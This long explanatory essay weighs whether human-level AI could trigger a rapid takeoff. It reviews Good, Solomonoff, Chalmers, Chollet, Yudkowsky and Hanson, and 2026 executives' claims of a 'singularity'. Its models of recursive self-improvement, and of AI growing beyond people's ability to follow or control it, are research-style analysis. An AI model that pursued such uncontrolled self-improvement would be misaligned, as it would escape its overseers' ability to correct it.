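# Could human-level AI trigger a rapid takeoff, and is it reasonable to call the idea overblown?

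## What the dispute is about

A rapid AI takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in about a year or less, because AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good published the argument for it in 1965, and by 2026 the heads of large companies were publicly disagreeing about it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer the same month that "it is made up that there's going to be a singularity" (Entrepreneur, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*).

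In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control, according to Riemer and Peter's *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). Executives used the word more freely in 2026. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" in May and that Elon Musk declared on 22 July that it had arrived. Musk repeated the claim on 22 November, two days after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no particular model and gave no specific evidence.

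The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined "singularity." In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions, including a merger of people with machines and growth beyond human control, and found that none fit the world of July 2026. His complaint is fair and explains part of the dispute. Altman had described an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as 'terrifying'*. That could accurately describe 2026 even if Vinge's break never comes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman himself thought we had passed the threshold, since Altman had recently given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research.

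### Three claims

People on both sides tend to run three claims together:

1. AI systems of the present kind lead to human-level AI.
2. Human-level AI triggers a rapid takeoff.
3. The result changes nearly everything.

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported on a November 2026 post by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. He wrote that coming models could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human ability and greatly speed up work in fields such as biology, weapons and economics. Each of these steps needs its own argument.

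Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory has a system that can do everything its best researchers do, so the first claim is true. The laboratory sets ten thousand copies to work on a successor, but the easy improvements are gone, each new one takes more effort than the last, and experiments have to wait for a limited supply of chips. The successor arrives about when people would have expected it anyway, so the second claim is false. Suppose instead that the copies succeed, and after eight months the laboratory has a system far more capable than any person. The third claim could still be false for a good while, because new medicines would still have to go through trials in patients, power stations would still take years to build, and courts might refuse to let a machine decide cases.

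Huang shows that a person can accept the first claim without accepting the second. In August 2026 he told investors that "for many tasks" the industry could say it had already achieved general human-level AI, and on 6 September he wrote that it "has arrived", as Duprey reports in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (2026). He wrote this while congratulating a customer on a model trained with Nvidia's chips, so the declaration is weak evidence about the model.

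The third claim can also hold without the second. The economics writer Noah Smith argues this in his November 2026 Noahpinion essay, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He points out that within about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and that nobody calls this an explosion. He expects machines to outdo people in most fields within a fairly small number of years if progress merely continues at its present rate. Refuting the takeoff argument would therefore not show that life will go on much as before.

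Whether a takeoff would be good or bad is a separate question. Huang was rejecting a forecast of harm when he told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and unscientific (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). A takeoff would not necessarily cause that harm, and AI could do great harm without one.

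### The vocabulary

Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person. Authors differ on how much of that work it must be able to do, which explains many apparent disagreements about when it will arrive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

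How broad an AI's abilities must be depends on the claim being disputed. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk's November post by observing that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, though a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots cannot do what an untrained 8-year-old can. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange. His point counts against using the word "superintelligence", and it gives some reason to expect slow change in manual work. It is a much weaker argument against a takeoff, because a system that cannot park a car might still design a better AI system.

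A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and a rapid takeoff lasts about a year or less. Timelines and takeoff speeds vary independently. For example, one forecaster may expect human-level AI in 2060 followed by a takeoff of weeks, and another may expect it in 2027 followed by thirty years of steady improvement.

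The remaining terms describe the feedback from AI to AI research, and they are the ones used least consistently. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found at least three meanings of the title phrase in use. Some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover nearly every technology in history. Others require the process to be fully automated, and still others stress feedback or acceleration even where people do part of the work. In the plainest usage, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. That definition leaves open whether progress speeds up.

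The ambiguity lets people argue about different claims. Riemer and Peter deny that today's AI can make itself smarter, because a model's weights stay fixed once training ends and a better model requires another training run. They also accept that models generate training data and write code for the systems around them. Altman drew much the same distinction in a 2025 essay, between a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and an AI that rewrites its own code unaided. The takeoff argument requires machines that shorten the time it takes to build the next machine. That next machine can come from an ordinary training run, so no machine has to edit itself while running.

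An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Some papers, including one by Cunningham and colleagues, reserve the term for something far stronger, in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. If the first doubling of some measure of ability takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings takes less than twenty-four months in total, so ability becomes infinite within two years. If the doublings instead take twelve months, then six, four, three and so on, with the nth taking 12/n months, the twelfth takes a single month. That is explosive enough for most purposes, but the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue, so ability never becomes infinite. Proving that nothing in the real world becomes infinite would therefore rule out the stronger kind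 of explosion but not the weaker kind.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate of AI ability keeps rising as ability rises, even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stop growing. Companies have been adding both, so accelerating progress may only reflect their increased spending. Even self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration for a time, then weakens as some input runs short.

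They also distinguish automating research from accelerating it. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still make slower progress, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them. Much of the argument over the second claim is about which grows faster.

### What "overblown" can mean

Calling the idea overblown can mean at least four things: that rapid takeoff is impossible, that it is unlikely, that it won't happen soon, or that takeoff is real but gradual. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

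Calling a takeoff impossible means claiming that some barrier would prevent it however the machines were designed. Riemer and Peter come close to this claim when they deny that there is a single scale of intelligence on which machines could surpass people. Supporting the claim would require a proof, a physical limit, or an ability that machines fail to acquire under every method anyone tries. A list of what present systems cannot do is not enough, because designs change. Frozen weights, for example, reflect how companies built models in 2026. And the lack of a single scale would not matter much if machines became skilled enough at AI research, the one ability that counts here.

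The claim that a rapid takeoff is unlikely rests on two kinds of evidence. One is the general record, since few forecasts of upheaval come true. The other is measurement of how fast research gets harder, how much AI helps with it, and which inputs run short. Low odds don't settle what to do, though. A city would close a bridge that had a one in twenty chance of falling down this year, even though it would probably stand. Williams (2026), himself a sceptic, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that sceptics have to allow that their opponents may be right, because he knows of no conclusive argument for the sceptical side. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. What those decisions should be depends on whether any precaution would work. Smith supposes that a takeoff is possible and that governments manage to halve the rate of progress. On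 his illustrative dates, the takeoff would then come in 2037 instead of 2032, and he doubts that the delay would make it safe.

Marcus holds the third reading, "not soon", at least in part. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as writing that if there is ever a single moment that later generations call the singularity, it will not fall in this decade. The evidence for this timeline is the list of abilities that AI still lacks, together with the rate at which such lists have been getting shorter. One missing ability, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is continued learning on the job, so that using a current system is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Unlike the other readings, "not soon" applies only for a limited time. It also implies nothing about speed, because a takeoff that starts in 2050 may be as abrupt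 as one that starts in 2027.

On the last reading, the process is under way and will go far, but over many years. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments support only the conclusion that self-improvement will be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven, and the effects on society more gradual, with the direction unchanged. Evidence for this reading would include a steady interval between one generation of AI and the next, and long delays between what a system can do and what people use it for. These are evidence for different claims, since slow adoption in hospitals supports gradual change in society but is almost no evidence about what happens inside an AI laboratory. Whether a change counts as gradual also depends on the comparison. A ten-year takeoff would not be rapid in the sense defined above, but it would be faster than the spread of electricity, which took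 decades to change how people lived.

### A quarrel about history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that much of the disagreement has little to do with the machines. The two political scientists divide the disputants into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and skeptics, who doubt that it can or will, with strong and weak versions of each. Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are strong transformationalists because they treat the outcome as inevitable, while Bostrom is a weak one because he treats it as likely. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast the distant future of technology but expect less dramatic change. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making while nearer obstacles remain.

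Their best example is the long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil concedes that each technology levels off, but he holds that a new one then takes over, so technology as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis sees an S-curve, which looks much like an exponential until it starts to flatten. No one can tell which curve is right by studying a particular computer chip. The two men disagree about how technology has developed over centuries and whether the pattern will hold.

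Neither way of reading history has a good record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal output doubled to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 per cent and still rising.

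They reduce the dispute to three questions and think science can't settle any of them. Can non-biological intelligence exist, and would anyone recognise it? How far ahead does it make sense to predict? Will innovations outrun the bottlenecks? They add that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden, because their view requires a favourable answer to all three questions.

Their paper dates from January 2025, and parts of it are out of date. The first question matters less to the takeoff argument than they suggest, because the argument needs only a system that can do the research, whether or not it counts as intelligent. The third can now be answered partly by measurement, at least inside AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration and list the figures that companies would have to publish for outsiders to check it, such as the share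 of technical advances that AI produces. Fisher and Severini's diagnosis fits the third claim best, because nobody can test in advance how superintelligence would affect a whole economy, and so both camps argue from the histories of coal, electricity and the internet.

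## 1965 to 2010: the original argument and its premises

The first version of the takeoff argument fits into three sentences. I. J. Good, who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, though some later writers date it to 1966). It has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
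2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

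The first three steps follow almost entirely from the definition, but the step Good calls unquestionable does not. For an explosion to happen, each better machine has to design a still better one, the gains must not shrink too fast, and each round has to be quick. Good gives no reason in his famous passage to expect any of this.

Good's argument also has a smaller gap: a machine that far surpasses people at design can build better machines than people can, but it may not be able to build one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers addresses this in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines that people are able to design, and a better designer can improve on the best of those. This reasoning supports one improvement in Good's argument, but doesn't show how large it would be.

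Good also started from a machine already far above every human. Whether a machine merely equal to a skilled person would start the process is a separate question. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

### Solomonoff's arithmetic

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, added speeds to Good's argument twenty years later in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simplified version of Solomonoff's model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines take over the research that produces these doublings. After the first doubling, the machine researchers run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months.

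| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2× |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4× |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8× |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days | 1,024× |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | about 1 million× |

The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 4, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

Solomonoff's own model was a little more careful. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and set it to 1 when the machines first match the human community. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then:

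- dc/dt = R·x (money buys researchers, and more of them as computing gets cheaper)
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c (computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers)

Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. After forty years of falling prices, ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 million dollars. If someone then spent ten million dollars a year on them, the community in the model would become infinite in about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to 21.5. A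 hundredfold difference in spending changes the time by less than a factor of five because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought the machine community could grow a hundredfold in those 11 years, and he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

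The argument depends on several assumptions, and changing them one at a time in the four-year version shows how much each matters. One is that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each takes 50 per cent more than the last, the doublings take 2 years, then 1.5, then 1.125, and the total is eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much research as the last, the machines' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes two years. If the research required grows faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

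Another assumption of the model is that only thinking takes time. Suppose instead that the first two-year doubling consists of 18 months of research and six months of building a factory, and that only the research time halves with each doubling. The doublings then take 24 months, 15, 10.5 and so on, approaching six months. Growth no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, and Ord proves that it never does unless the time for one round of the loop shrinks towards zero. The slower process still produces 14 doublings in ten years, a gain of about 16,000 times, compared with five doublings, or 32 times, without the feedback.

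Finally, the machines in the model become faster and more numerous but not smarter, and a mediocre researcher might not produce in a thousand years what a brilliant one does in ten. Chalmers calls the increase in speed a speed explosion and points out that either it or an intelligence explosion could happen without the other.

### Vinge's dates and Kurzweil's doubt

Solomonoff's equations track the price of hardware, and several early forecasters also relied on hardware. Vernor Vinge was more cautious about doing so. In 1993 he predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, but his *The Coming Technological Singularity* treats software as the probable obstacle, with many false starts before thinking machines arrive, and only after hardware has substantially overtaken the brain. Chalmers, who collected the early forecasts, agreed that software was the main obstacle. He also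 recorded that in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, a prediction Yudkowsky later disowned.

Good's predicted date has passed, and Vinge's predicted window has about four years left. The misses are good evidence against using the price of computing to predict AI timelines, but they have little bearing on takeoff speed.

Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise the singularity, but he doubted that growth could become infinite. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Kurzweil preferred a formula in which ability A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. This would happen, for example, if the number of machine researchers grew with A and each became slightly more productive as the community grew. Ability would then grow as a double exponential, and over equal intervals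 it might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100,000,000. It would always stay finite, but growth this fast would do little to reassure anyone worried about the four-year version.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers thought that academics had neglected the argument because it sounded speculative, and he restructured it so that opponents would have to choose a premise to deny. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, a lower bar than in most later definitions, which require it to match a skilled person. He defines superintelligence as exceeding the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

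1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but his premises could all be true even if going from human-level AI to superintelligence took forty years. An argument for a takeoff of a year or less therefore needs another premise about speed.

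He gives two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate designers should be able to do so faster.

The step beyond human level depends on how people build the first human-level AI, because some methods are easy to extend and others are not. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but improving the process doesn't produce smarter children. Similarly, even a perfect emulation of a brain would only match the original. Machine learning is easier to extend because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. It has since become the dominant method, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

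Good called the step to superintelligence unquestionable, but Chalmers identifies a premise it needs. This is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, each machine is still more intelligent than its maker, as Good required, but even an infinite series never gets more than about 22 per cent above where it started.

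Chalmers notes that the thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for some type of system that people can build. His argument therefore does not rely on unlimited growth, the idea that many critics attack.

He offers little support for the thesis. He says that small differences in design ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is that Turing designed the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticizes this example on two grounds in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, it comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of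 Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and Turing's computer could not design anything. Thorstad is right, and his criticism removes the main support for the thesis, though it does not show that the thesis is false.

Chalmers himself saw another weakness, which is that whether gains in intelligence are proportionate depends on the scale used to measure it. Taking the logarithm of any measure turns steady percentage gains into steady additions, even though the machines are the same. He therefore restated the argument without a general measure of intelligence. This version needs only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as doing science. It also answers critics who deny that there is any single scale of intelligence. But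 the link still has to be shown, since an explosion in programming ability might do very little for diplomacy, for example.

He thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would probably be a decision not to pursue one. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not block such research, for fear that a rival would succeed first.

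### Limits that stop only an endless explosion

Some objections, most obviously physical limits, refute Solomonoff's infinity but do little to weaken the case for a finite explosion. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser chips need more energy and risk overheating, and that a new chip factory costs billions. He also recalls a model from 1960 in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. The model is a good warning against extending a curve indefinitely. But the population did more than double after 1960, so anyone who ignored the infinity and prepared for a much more crowded world would have been right to do so.

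François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, offered a toy model of the same kind of limit in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that fit within a career's effort. Over 100 runs, the first researcher averaged 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially. He then modelled a self-improving AI in which each discovery is smaller than the last by a constant factor and the speed-up from accumulated knowledge levels off. He found that the AI's rate of progress falls towards zero.

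The simulation doesn't support the conclusion very well. At a constant rate of decline, the third researcher would have scored about 120, not 246, so the decline was already slowing. The second model is circular, because discoveries that shrink by a constant factor always add up to a finite amount. Chollet told readers to treat the model as something from a random blog, and he allowed that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained.

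A ceiling on intelligence would prevent any explosion only if it lay close to human ability. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Go offers some evidence that human ability can be far below the ceiling, even after centuries of play. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from scratch by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any human.

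### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet's better-known essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), makes a bolder claim that, if true, would rule out even a limited explosion. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone achieves little. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

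Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence does not exist. The theorem is true, but "all possible problems" includes universes without any patterns, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is no more likely to be biased than before. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads next at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Its estimate starts at one half and moves toward the coin's actual bias, whatever that is, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 per cent. A person who also notices repeating sequences is more general still. In a world with patterns, some minds are therefore more general than others, and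 the theorem does not rule out a takeoff.

Chollet also cites evidence from human lives. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human intelligence, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve its outstanding problems. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that no human could reach the Moon. He adds that AlphaGo Zero needed no upbringing among Go masters.

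I would not put much weight on that last example, and nor should anyone else; Go can be played millions of times inside a computer, whereas

 the test of a new idea in AI research may be a training run that takes weeks and a great many chips. The chimpanzee comparison is the stronger reply. It shows that Chollet's evidence fits a world in which much greater intelligence would achieve a great deal.

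Chollet also holds that neither an individual person nor a single AI could build a superhuman AI, because that takes a whole civilisation. Yudkowsky cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. People combine their abilities poorly because they have to talk to one another. Solomonoff had made a similar point in 1985. He argued that the parts of one large machine can share everything they hold in full detail, so a machine with n times the capacity should be more than n times as productive. In any case, a company with a human-level system would run many copies of it and give them the same libraries and tools that people use, so the takeoff argument doesn't depend on a single AI working alone.

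Chollet's surviving argument is that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster, with the rest of the gain lost to waiting for experiments. Nobody had measured this by 2017. But Chollet's position requires almost no speedup, which is harder to believe than Yudkowsky's guess.

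### Ideas that get harder to find

The most serious objection concerns the difficulty of research. Chollet argues that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He thinks physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts much of what Chollet says about intelligence, but holds that science has been accelerating because each advance supplies tools for the next. He thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. Yudkowsky concedes that the pace has been steady in recent decades and blames human bureaucracy, but gives no evidence for that explanation in his reply.

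Progress in physics over a half-century is hard to measure, so Thorstad's figures are more useful. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. To keep transistor counts doubling regularly from 1971 to 2014, chipmakers had to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. An AI that took over the research would still face the harder problems that remain.

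He is right that machines would face the same decline in research productivity, but the variations on Solomonoff's model showed that they would not necessarily slow down. In the chip figures, research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, with a doubling every two years, so each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Adding that increase to the four-year model raises the total to about 4.7 years. The calculation is crude because it assumes that doubling the speed of the machine researchers doubles their output, and that factories keep up. But it does show that an explosion is compatible with a steep fall in research productivity, because machine researchers, unlike human ones, get faster as chips improve.

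The objection therefore rules out an explosion, even a short one, only if difficulty grows faster than the machines' research output. Neither Chollet's history of science nor Thorstad's examples measure these two rates for AI. Later researchers tried to measure them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows.

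Thorstad makes a related argument about computing power. Transistor counts in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves like this, explosive growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

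The problem is again the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means tenfold better odds of winning, whoever the players are. As Ord notes, the same chess progress is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The argument works well against anyone who equates transistor counts with intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly machines could improve at AI research, the ability that drives the feedback.

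### One slow part

An explosion could also fail if a single input does not speed up. Thorstad points out that if machines accelerate nine tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, and that the world economy has kept growing because they often succeed. That is a fair account of history, but they have not always succeeded, and some workarounds took decades to find.

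A permanent bottleneck of any size rules out endless acceleration, but its effect on a finite explosion depends on its size. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, ten years of progress could still fit into one, which would be an intelligence explosion by most people's standards. If half stays at its old speed, the same progress would take at least five years. Thorstad shows that bottlenecks are likely, and lists mining, factory construction and power generation among them, but he does not estimate how much of AI research they hold up.

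Thorstad thinks sustained explosive growth is such an extraordinary claim that its defenders must provide extraordinary evidence, and he grants only that the idea is physically possible. This seems a reasonable demand of anyone confident that machines will soon exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. It has less force against more modest forecasts, and Thorstad himself accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a later assessment of the philosophers' criticisms, similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

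## 2008 to 2018: sudden or gradual takeoff

If machines speed up research, one team might pull far ahead of everyone else, or the whole world might speed up together. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent much of November and December 2008 arguing about this on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself until it could outdo the rest of the world combined, perhaps within weeks or even hours, a scenario that became known as "foom". Hanson expected many small gains, which firms would copy and sell to one another, so that nobody got very far ahead. The e-book of the debate also covers a second round, held in person in 2011.

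### A loop that speeds up or dies out

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, so the total gain after t years is y = m·t. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the interest also earns interest, so dy/dt = m·y and the investment grows as e^(m·t). Evolution stayed much the same while it improved human brains, and brains stayed much the same while they improved technology, but an AI that redesigned itself would get better at making improvements. Yudkowsky thought that such a loop would either die out quickly, because each improvement led to too few others, or accelerate too fast for anyone to follow. People could keep up only if returns diminished at just the right rate, a narrow range he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

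Commenters on the post pointed out that the growth rate m can take any value, so the equation allows slow growth as well as fast. Money reinvested at 3 per cent a year also compounds, but it takes 23 years to double. One commenter, Phil, noted that Yudkowsky had also said nobody could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically, which makes it hard to rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds people can follow are a tiny part of all possible speeds, so the process will probably run at some other speed. But as Phil replied, people would do all the early work on such a system, so the process has to start at human speed. How long it stays at that speed depends on numbers that neither of them had.

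Yudkowsky also expected a jump because computers might already be much faster than thinking requires, with only the right program missing. Later writers call this a hardware overhang. Whoever found the program could run it at great speed even before it had improved itself.

### Apes and economies

Yudkowsky's best historical example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago, but only humans build spacecraft. He took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, beyond which a small addition makes a mind far more powerful. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) he guessed that one improvement had led to another, for example that getting better at modelling other apes had helped our ancestors model themselves. He called the evidence for a threshold light, because a few million years is enough time for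 many changes.

Hanson thought humans had gained the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture, which can be gained only once. If so, an AI trained on human writing already has much of the benefit and wouldn't get a second such jump. The human example still shows that a modest change in design can greatly change what an animal can do. But it is poor evidence for self-improvement, because people built spacecraft with much the same brains that their ancestors used to make stone tools.

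Hanson relied on economic history instead. His *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) divides the human past into eras of fairly steady growth, measured by population in the earliest era.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
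| A new era, if the pattern holds | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60- to 250-fold |

The last row applies Hanson's factors to the present doubling time. His article gives a new doubling time of a week to a month, which is somewhat faster than its figures imply. He calculated that if the next change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign of the change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

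This is an extremely fast takeoff, although people remember Hanson as the gradualist. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes on wages, so he reasoned that only a substitute for human labour could change the economy's growth rate. Machines that only matched people in most mental work would be enough, because factories can produce workers faster than parents and schools can, and at a falling price. He expected these machines to be computer copies of scanned human brains.

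Two transitions are very little evidence for a third, and Hanson admitted that the older figures are speculative. No one fully understands why the Industrial Revolution happened, either. But his history shows that the world economy's growth rate can change by a large factor, and that both changes took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. This is a good reason to doubt that growth must stay at a few per cent a year.

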